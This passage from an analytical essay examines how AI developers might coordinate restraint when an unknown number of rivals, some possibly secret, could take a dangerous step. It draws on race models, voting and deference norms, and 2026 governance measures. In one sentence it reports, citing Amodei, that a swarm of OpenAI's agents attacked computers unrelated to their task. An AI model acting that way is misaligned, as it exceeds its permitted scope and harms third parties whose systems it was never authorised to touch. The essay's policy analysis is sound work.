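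OpenAI's equivalent policy, the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer had developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Suspecting a secret programme would not be enough, so uncertainty about hidden rivals keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place, whereas it can release Anthropic from its promise to delay. The two clauses cover different things, however, because OpenAI's concerns the strength of its safeguards and does not oblige it to stop training because it is ahead.

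### How much of a lead can a developer spend?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. He thinks that if slowing down gained a year or two before models reached critical capabilities, researchers could use the time to reduce the danger greatly. But he also writes that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", so he proposes that developers in democracies slow down together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he does not want any slowdown to let China overtake.

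The lead over China therefore limits how long developers can delay. If the lead is six to twelve months, a six-week delay would use up 23% of it at the short end and 12% at the long end. This calculation assumes that outsiders know about the leading Chinese developer. If a secret project were only a month behind, the same delay would use up the whole lead without anyone noticing. The mere possibility of such a project could also become a reason never to delay.

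Amodei's assumption is fairly reasonable for new frontier models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes the democracies' lead to computing power, which is harder to hide than a clever method. The assumption is less reasonable for capabilities that a few thousand chips can reproduce.

In the second essay, Amodei rejects one version of going first. He writes that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example that others copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so someone who fully accepted the replaceability argument could not make it. They would think a slightly less dangerous version was still worth building.

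Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Anthropic's shorter voluntary wait could reflect fear of being overtaken, although Amodei describes it as an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words.

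### What race models add

Race models drop the assumption made so far that developers want the same outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

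If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ/(ne)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Safety falls as n rises because a team's own safety matters only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, while cutting safety still improves its chances by the same amount.

The table shows the chance of disaster, newly calculated from the model, when μ is 4 and e is 1. An e of 1 means that each team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

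| Number of teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

A disaster is more likely here when there are more teams and when teams know more about each other's capability. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival knows that taking many safety precautions could let the rival overtake it.

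In a race, undercounting the teams lowers the risk. If ten teams that know nobody's capability all believe there are only five, the chance of disaster is 20% instead of 60%. Undercounting has the opposite effect among well-meaning actors who apply the correction, leading to more wrongful action. Publishing a higher count could therefore make developers more careful or less careful, depending on whether they fear the step itself or losing the race.

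With five teams that know only their own capability, halving the enmity between them (e) cuts the chance of disaster from 33% to 4%. So politicians who describe losing the AI race as the end of everything make the race more dangerous if developers believe them.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals can relax when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety further when they learn they are close. So revealing a hidden project would help if it were far behind, and might do harm if it were level with the leaders. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

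A newer model has only two players, but they can pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes it as the work of KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control and doubts about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, that last case ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. This is a reason to doubt that export controls alone would make it safe for the leader to slow down.

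These models are of little help when the number of rivals is unknown. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team knows the number of teams and that none can drop out. The models do show that acting on the replaceability argument can be rational for each developer and still leave all of them worse off.

### Is h really fixed?

In the replaceability argument, h (the chance that at least one other developer takes the step) is fixed, but it actually depends partly on whether other developers accept the argument. Suppose only the first to take the step does any harm, and each of five developers thinks its own version would be 20% less harmful than a rival's. Each should then go first if h is above 80%. If each thinks every other developer has a 5% chance of acting, h is 19% and they all hold back. If each thinks the chance is 40%, h is 87% and they all try to go first. Either expectation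 can be self-fulfilling. Restraint is harder to sustain with more developers. Five developers stop holding back once each thinks the others have more than a 33% chance of acting, while for twenty the threshold is 8%.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. He also points out that Anthropic is asking for a slower race while winning it. A defender of the argument can correctly answer that a single company cannot regulate its rivals, but the company can still affect what they do. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's racing induces others to race. Amodei partly concedes this when he writes that being ahead accelerates the field. If going ahead raises h, a developer can't use the higher h to justify having gone ahead.

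Restraint may also lower h, since some followers may depend on the leaders' models. If they do, mtslive suggests in *America First*, American companies might slow everyone down by releasing less. mtslive calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on public American models.

Even when h is 1, holding back can delay the step. If preparation reduces the harm by 2% a month, a five-month delay reduces it by about 10%, so a developer can justify going first only if it is at least that much safer than whoever would have come next. This argument fails if nobody uses the delay to prepare, or if a hidden rival acts the next day.

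Others doubt that it matters so much who acts. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. If the answers are weak, R is not much larger than D, and the case for going first is weak.

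An older moral objection comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1973 described George, an unemployed chemist offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such work, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams complained that judging only by outcomes makes this case too easy, because it ignores George's special responsibility for his own actions. This won't persuade someone who cares only about outcomes. But even by that standard, the argument for George taking the job is that he would do the research more slowly than the other chemist, which a developer that goes first can't claim.

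## Which kinds of deference work without a known count?

A developer that wants to hold back still has to decide whose judgment to defer to. Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. They distinguish recognising that others could take the same step alone, which most of the remedies require, from identifying those others, which only some require.

A remedy that doesn't require knowing the number of actors can still fail when some of them are hidden. The group can't consider a hidden actor's opinion and, much worse, can't hold that actor to its decision.

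The table compares the remedies using the earlier example, in which any of twenty capable actors could start a training run and each has a test that is right 75% of the time. All twenty follow the same remedy. Percentages without a named source are new calculations.

| Remedy | What each actor has to know | Wrongful action | Missed benefit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The correction, without communication | How many others could act | 43% | 18% |
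| Shared deliberation that pools every test result | Who the others are | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Actual majority vote | Who the others are | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Guessed majority vote, based only on one's own result | Nothing about the others | 99.7% | under 0.1% |
| One designated decider | Whether it is the decider | 25% | 25% |

### Deliberating and voting

Deliberation and voting give the same result here only because every test is equally reliable. In practice, deliberation could do better, since developers could explain how strong their evidence is and discover errors they share. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the parties may be unable to identify one another, that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing, and that sharing the information may itself be dangerous.

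That last problem already affects AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If developers pooled such evidence to decide whether a training run was wise, they would also help one another carry it out.

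A vote reveals less because each developer only says yes or no. It also works fairly well when some developers don't vote. If eleven of the twenty actors vote and the other nine accept the result, the rates of wrongful action and missed benefit are both 3.4%.

If the nine are hidden and do not accept the result, the vote is almost useless. Suppose the eleven vote no on a harmful step, and each hidden actor goes ahead if its own test is favourable. The chance that at least one of them takes the step is

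1 − 0.75^9 = 92%

A hidden actor that shares the voters' goal should not behave like this if it can see the result. When a vote among eleven honest voters fails, at least six of their tests were unfavourable and at most five were favourable, so one more favourable test can at best balance the evidence. A hidden actor that knows only that the vote failed should put the chance that the step is good at about 10%, despite its own favourable test. It does not need to know how many other hidden actors there are. A public vote can therefore restrain actors the voters have never heard of, if those actors want the same outcome as the voters and trust them to be honest. A state that hides a programme to gain an advantage probably does not want the same outcome.

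How much hidden developers matter depends on the step. For a new frontier model, the earlier estimate was about five visible developers and an 8% chance of a hidden one. If the five vote and any hidden developer follows its own test, the chance of wrongful action rises only from 10% to 12%. For matching today's frontier within about nine months, the estimate was ten visible developers and perhaps two hidden ones. If two hidden developers ignored the vote, the chance of wrongful action would rise from 2% to 45%.

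### Guessing the vote, or letting one actor decide

Actors that cannot communicate could each guess whether a majority of capable actors would vote for the step, and take it only if they expect so. This needs no exact count, because a clear majority among the visible actors is usually a majority of the whole group. If only three of eleven visible actors are in favour, for example, eight of nine hidden ones would have to be in favour to make a majority of the twenty.

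An actor's own test is often its best clue to what the others think. An actor with a favourable result and no other information should expect a majority to agree with it about 75% of the time. If all twenty reason this way, everyone with a favourable result acts, and the guessed vote does no good. Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm to help somewhat even when the guesses are inaccurate, provided that the most optimistic actors realise that they are unusually optimistic. To realise this, they need evidence such as published safety tests or a rival's announced delay, which hidden actors don't provide.

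Another norm gives the decision to one arbitrary member of the group. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the tallest person able to take the step decides, and everyone else holds back. In their model, with normally distributed errors, this does nearly as well as the best threshold. The group uses only one person's estimate, but nobody has to know how many shorter people could take the step.

It fails if a hidden group has a tallest member of its own. With two deciders, wrongful action rises from 25% to 44%, and with three it reaches 58%. (Missed benefit falls at the same time, from 25% to 6% and then 2%, so the second decider leaves the average error unchanged. That is little comfort to someone who mainly fears the harmful run.)

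The norm works better if the ranking is public. Suppose everyone knows the heights of the eleven visible actors, and each hidden actor also knows its own. Most hidden actors will then see that somebody taller could act, and hold back. The only actors who decide will be the tallest visible actor, who doesn't know about the hidden ones, and any hidden actor taller than all eleven. If heights are random, the chance of wrongful action is 37%, compared with more than 90% when hidden actors simply follow their own tests. If only a publicly known actor may decide, the chance returns to 25%. Both reductions depend on the hidden actors wanting to comply.

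Bostrom and colleagues point out that their own example offers no protection against the decider's biases and that people are very unlikely to accept it. For AI developers, the obvious equivalent of height is computing power. OpenAI would then make the decision, based on estimates for December 2025, and neither its rivals nor the Chinese government would agree to that.

### Deferring to laws and other institutions

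A company that obeys a law against a training run doesn't need to know how many others could break it. Informal rules can work the same way. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. The journals didn't need a list of every scientist who might make such a discovery, because anyone who wanted to publish with them had to submit a paper. Cloud companies and chip manufacturers could screen large training runs similarly, though there is little sign that they do.

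If no suitable institution exists, the parties can agree to wait for one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the work. The precedent is encouraging, but the scientists gave up some months of research, while AI developers would also give up revenue and perhaps their lead.

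Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national law can also create a new unilateralist's curse among nations, because the nation with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it. The relevant count is then the number of states, which is smaller and easier to estimate than the number of developers. The ten visible developers that could probably match today's frontier within about nine months all belong to American or Chinese companies.

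Even a few states can do a lot of harm. Suppose two countries have five developers each, and each country allows the step if most of its five favour it. The chance of wrongful action is 20%, compared with 2% if all ten developers vote together. A government running a secret programme is also unlikely to let its own law constrain it.

### Whose opinions are missing?

A vote among capable actors can mislead even when all of them are known. Some organisations cannot take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that leaving them out may skew the vote in favour of the step.

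The effect could be large. Suppose forty organisations each judge early on whether a new kind of AI system would do good. Each is independently right 75% of the time, and only those that think the system would do good build it. About ten build it if it is harmful, and about thirty if it is good. In both cases the builders will vote for it unanimously unless they have learned something since. A majority vote of all forty would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

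In this example, the count of builders is strong evidence. Ten out of forty would be a bad sign, while thirty would be a good one. But the two cases are hard to tell apart if some organisations build in secret, and those that quietly decide against building are as hard to detect as the hidden builders.

AI developers are probably not selected this strictly. Many organisations stay out because they lack money or chips, whatever they think of the step. Builders also learn things that outsiders can't, and some of their employees now want training to stop. A state might start a secret programme because it fears a rival's, not because it thinks the technology is safe. Builders are plausibly more optimistic than those who declined, but how much more is unclear.

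One option is to let a wider group decide, not only the actors who could take the step. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone competent to judge the step, or everyone it would affect. They imagine three actors who could take a step that two of them favour, while almost all of the millions it would affect think it would do harm. It seems morally better to ask the millions. A wider group might also have supported Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which the others with access to them presumably opposed.

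A wider electorate has another advantage when the count is unknown, because nobody needs a list of capable actors to hold the vote. Bostrom and colleagues favor the narrow electorate partly because its members are often relatively easy to identify. That may be so for twenty nations with the technology to cool the planet, but AI developers with secret projects are not easy to identify.

The main objection to widening the vote is that outsiders may lack the evidence they need. Giving them the results of a dangerous experiment could spread the danger, and few people can assess a training run even with the results. In practice, a legislature or regulator with access to confidential evidence would probably decide on the public's behalf. The decision would then depend on national law, which has the same problem when several nations are involved.

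There is also a case for a narrower electorate. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a vote, and the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, since it would influence the others without giving anything up, and excluding it might encourage nations to comply. But the excluded nation could still go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues do not decide between wider and narrower electorates.

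### Bringing hidden actors under a shared rule

The alternative is to have fewer hidden actors. In the example with eleven voters and nine hidden actors, each hidden actor that joins the agreement removes one factor of 0.75 from the chance that nobody breaks it, but the first few make little difference.

| Hidden actors left | Chance that at least one takes a harmful step after a "no" vote |
|---:|---:|
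| 9 | 92% |
| 6 | 82% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 0 | 0% |

Even if a register identifies six of the nine developers, the group is therefore still more likely than not to take the harmful step. By this standard, the measures under way in December 2026 achieve little, because most of them apply to developers that everybody already knows about.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one of these. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that six companies signed voluntarily on 29 September. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met American officials on 3 December and agreed to hire the auditors by the end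 of the month and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027.

The accord could reduce uncertainty about how carefully its six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) judge a step. It doesn't reduce uncertainty about the number of capable developers, because all six were already known. No Chinese company signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no common auditor or testing method, so two companies' favourable results may not mean the same thing. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which is a modest form of shared deliberation.

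Evaluators embedded in a laboratory can reveal more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will be able to examine some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such access reduces uncertainty about what a visible developer has already trained in private.

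In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of the employee-like access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even full access to OpenAI would provide no information about a developer that has no evaluators.

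METR now works inside both companies, so it can see evidence that neither would show the other. An evaluator in that position could in principle tell each developer how many others had unfavourable results without revealing any methods, if its agreements allowed this. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, includes a stronger version in which a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of those developers pause if any model fails.

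If developers pause after any failed test, the most pessimistic result determines the decision, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If five developers independently test the same good step and each test is right 75% of the time, there is a 76% chance that at least one test will fail. With twenty developers, the chance rises to 99.7%. The rule makes more sense when a failure reveals a dangerous capability in one particular model than when it is a noisy answer to a question all the developers share.

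A legal duty to disclose could cover developers that would not disclose voluntarily. Anthropic has proposed rules, aimed mainly at the American federal government, under which an agency could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. The Decoder reports that the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also meet a size threshold, such as more than $500 million in AI revenue. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot and DeepSeek fell below the compute threshold, so the rules would not have covered them even if American law had applied to them.

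Compute reporting would require chip sellers and cloud companies to tell a regulator who uses large numbers of chips. The regulator could then find a well-funded laboratory that has no product or public models, but it would not find smuggled chips, a government's own data centres or a project below the reporting threshold.

### What the United States and China have agreed

National rules don't stop the United States and China from acting separately, so an understanding between them would be especially valuable. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described it as a direct line for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release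 (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two were due to meet again in mid-December.

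An incident channel can reveal that the other side has a dangerous system only after something has gone wrong, and if that side reports it. Exchanging test methods might help both governments to judge a step better, or it might give them the same blind spots. Neither measure lets one government find out whether the other has a secret programme, and neither commits them to hold back from a training run. Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will not treat the other's restraint as evidence about safety, or its objections as a reason to wait.

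An agreement to hold back would need verification, and Amodei, who makes global coordination the last of his three steps, warns that checking compliance will be difficult. A letter in July was still asking for tools to help the world "pace" AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories did not want a pause now but wanted the option of one later. Because small projects are easier to hide, an agreement would be easier to verify for the most expensive steps than for those many smaller actors could take.

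### When openness makes a race worse

Finding the hidden actors could also do harm. In the race models described earlier, teams cut back on safety when they learn that they have more rivals or that a rival is close behind. A developer that learns of a secret project as advanced as its own might respond by speeding up.

Revealing how a rival works is even riskier. METR's assessment concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining what drives the speedup was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but it could still be right. If the method spread, it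 would also increase the number of capable developers.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and a vote requires only conclusions. If developers know each other's verdicts but not their methods, they can defer without helping one another to catch up. However, they have to trust the evaluator, and they cannot tell whether several favourable verdicts rest on the same mistake.

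The count can also stay confidential under a binding rule. The regulator needs to know who the capable developers are so that it can check on them, but the developers do not need to know about one another. Each needs to know only that the rule applies to everyone and that the regulator is likely to catch anyone who breaks it. No regulator can yet promise that it is likely to catch steps that require only a few thousand chips or that a foreign government can take in secret.
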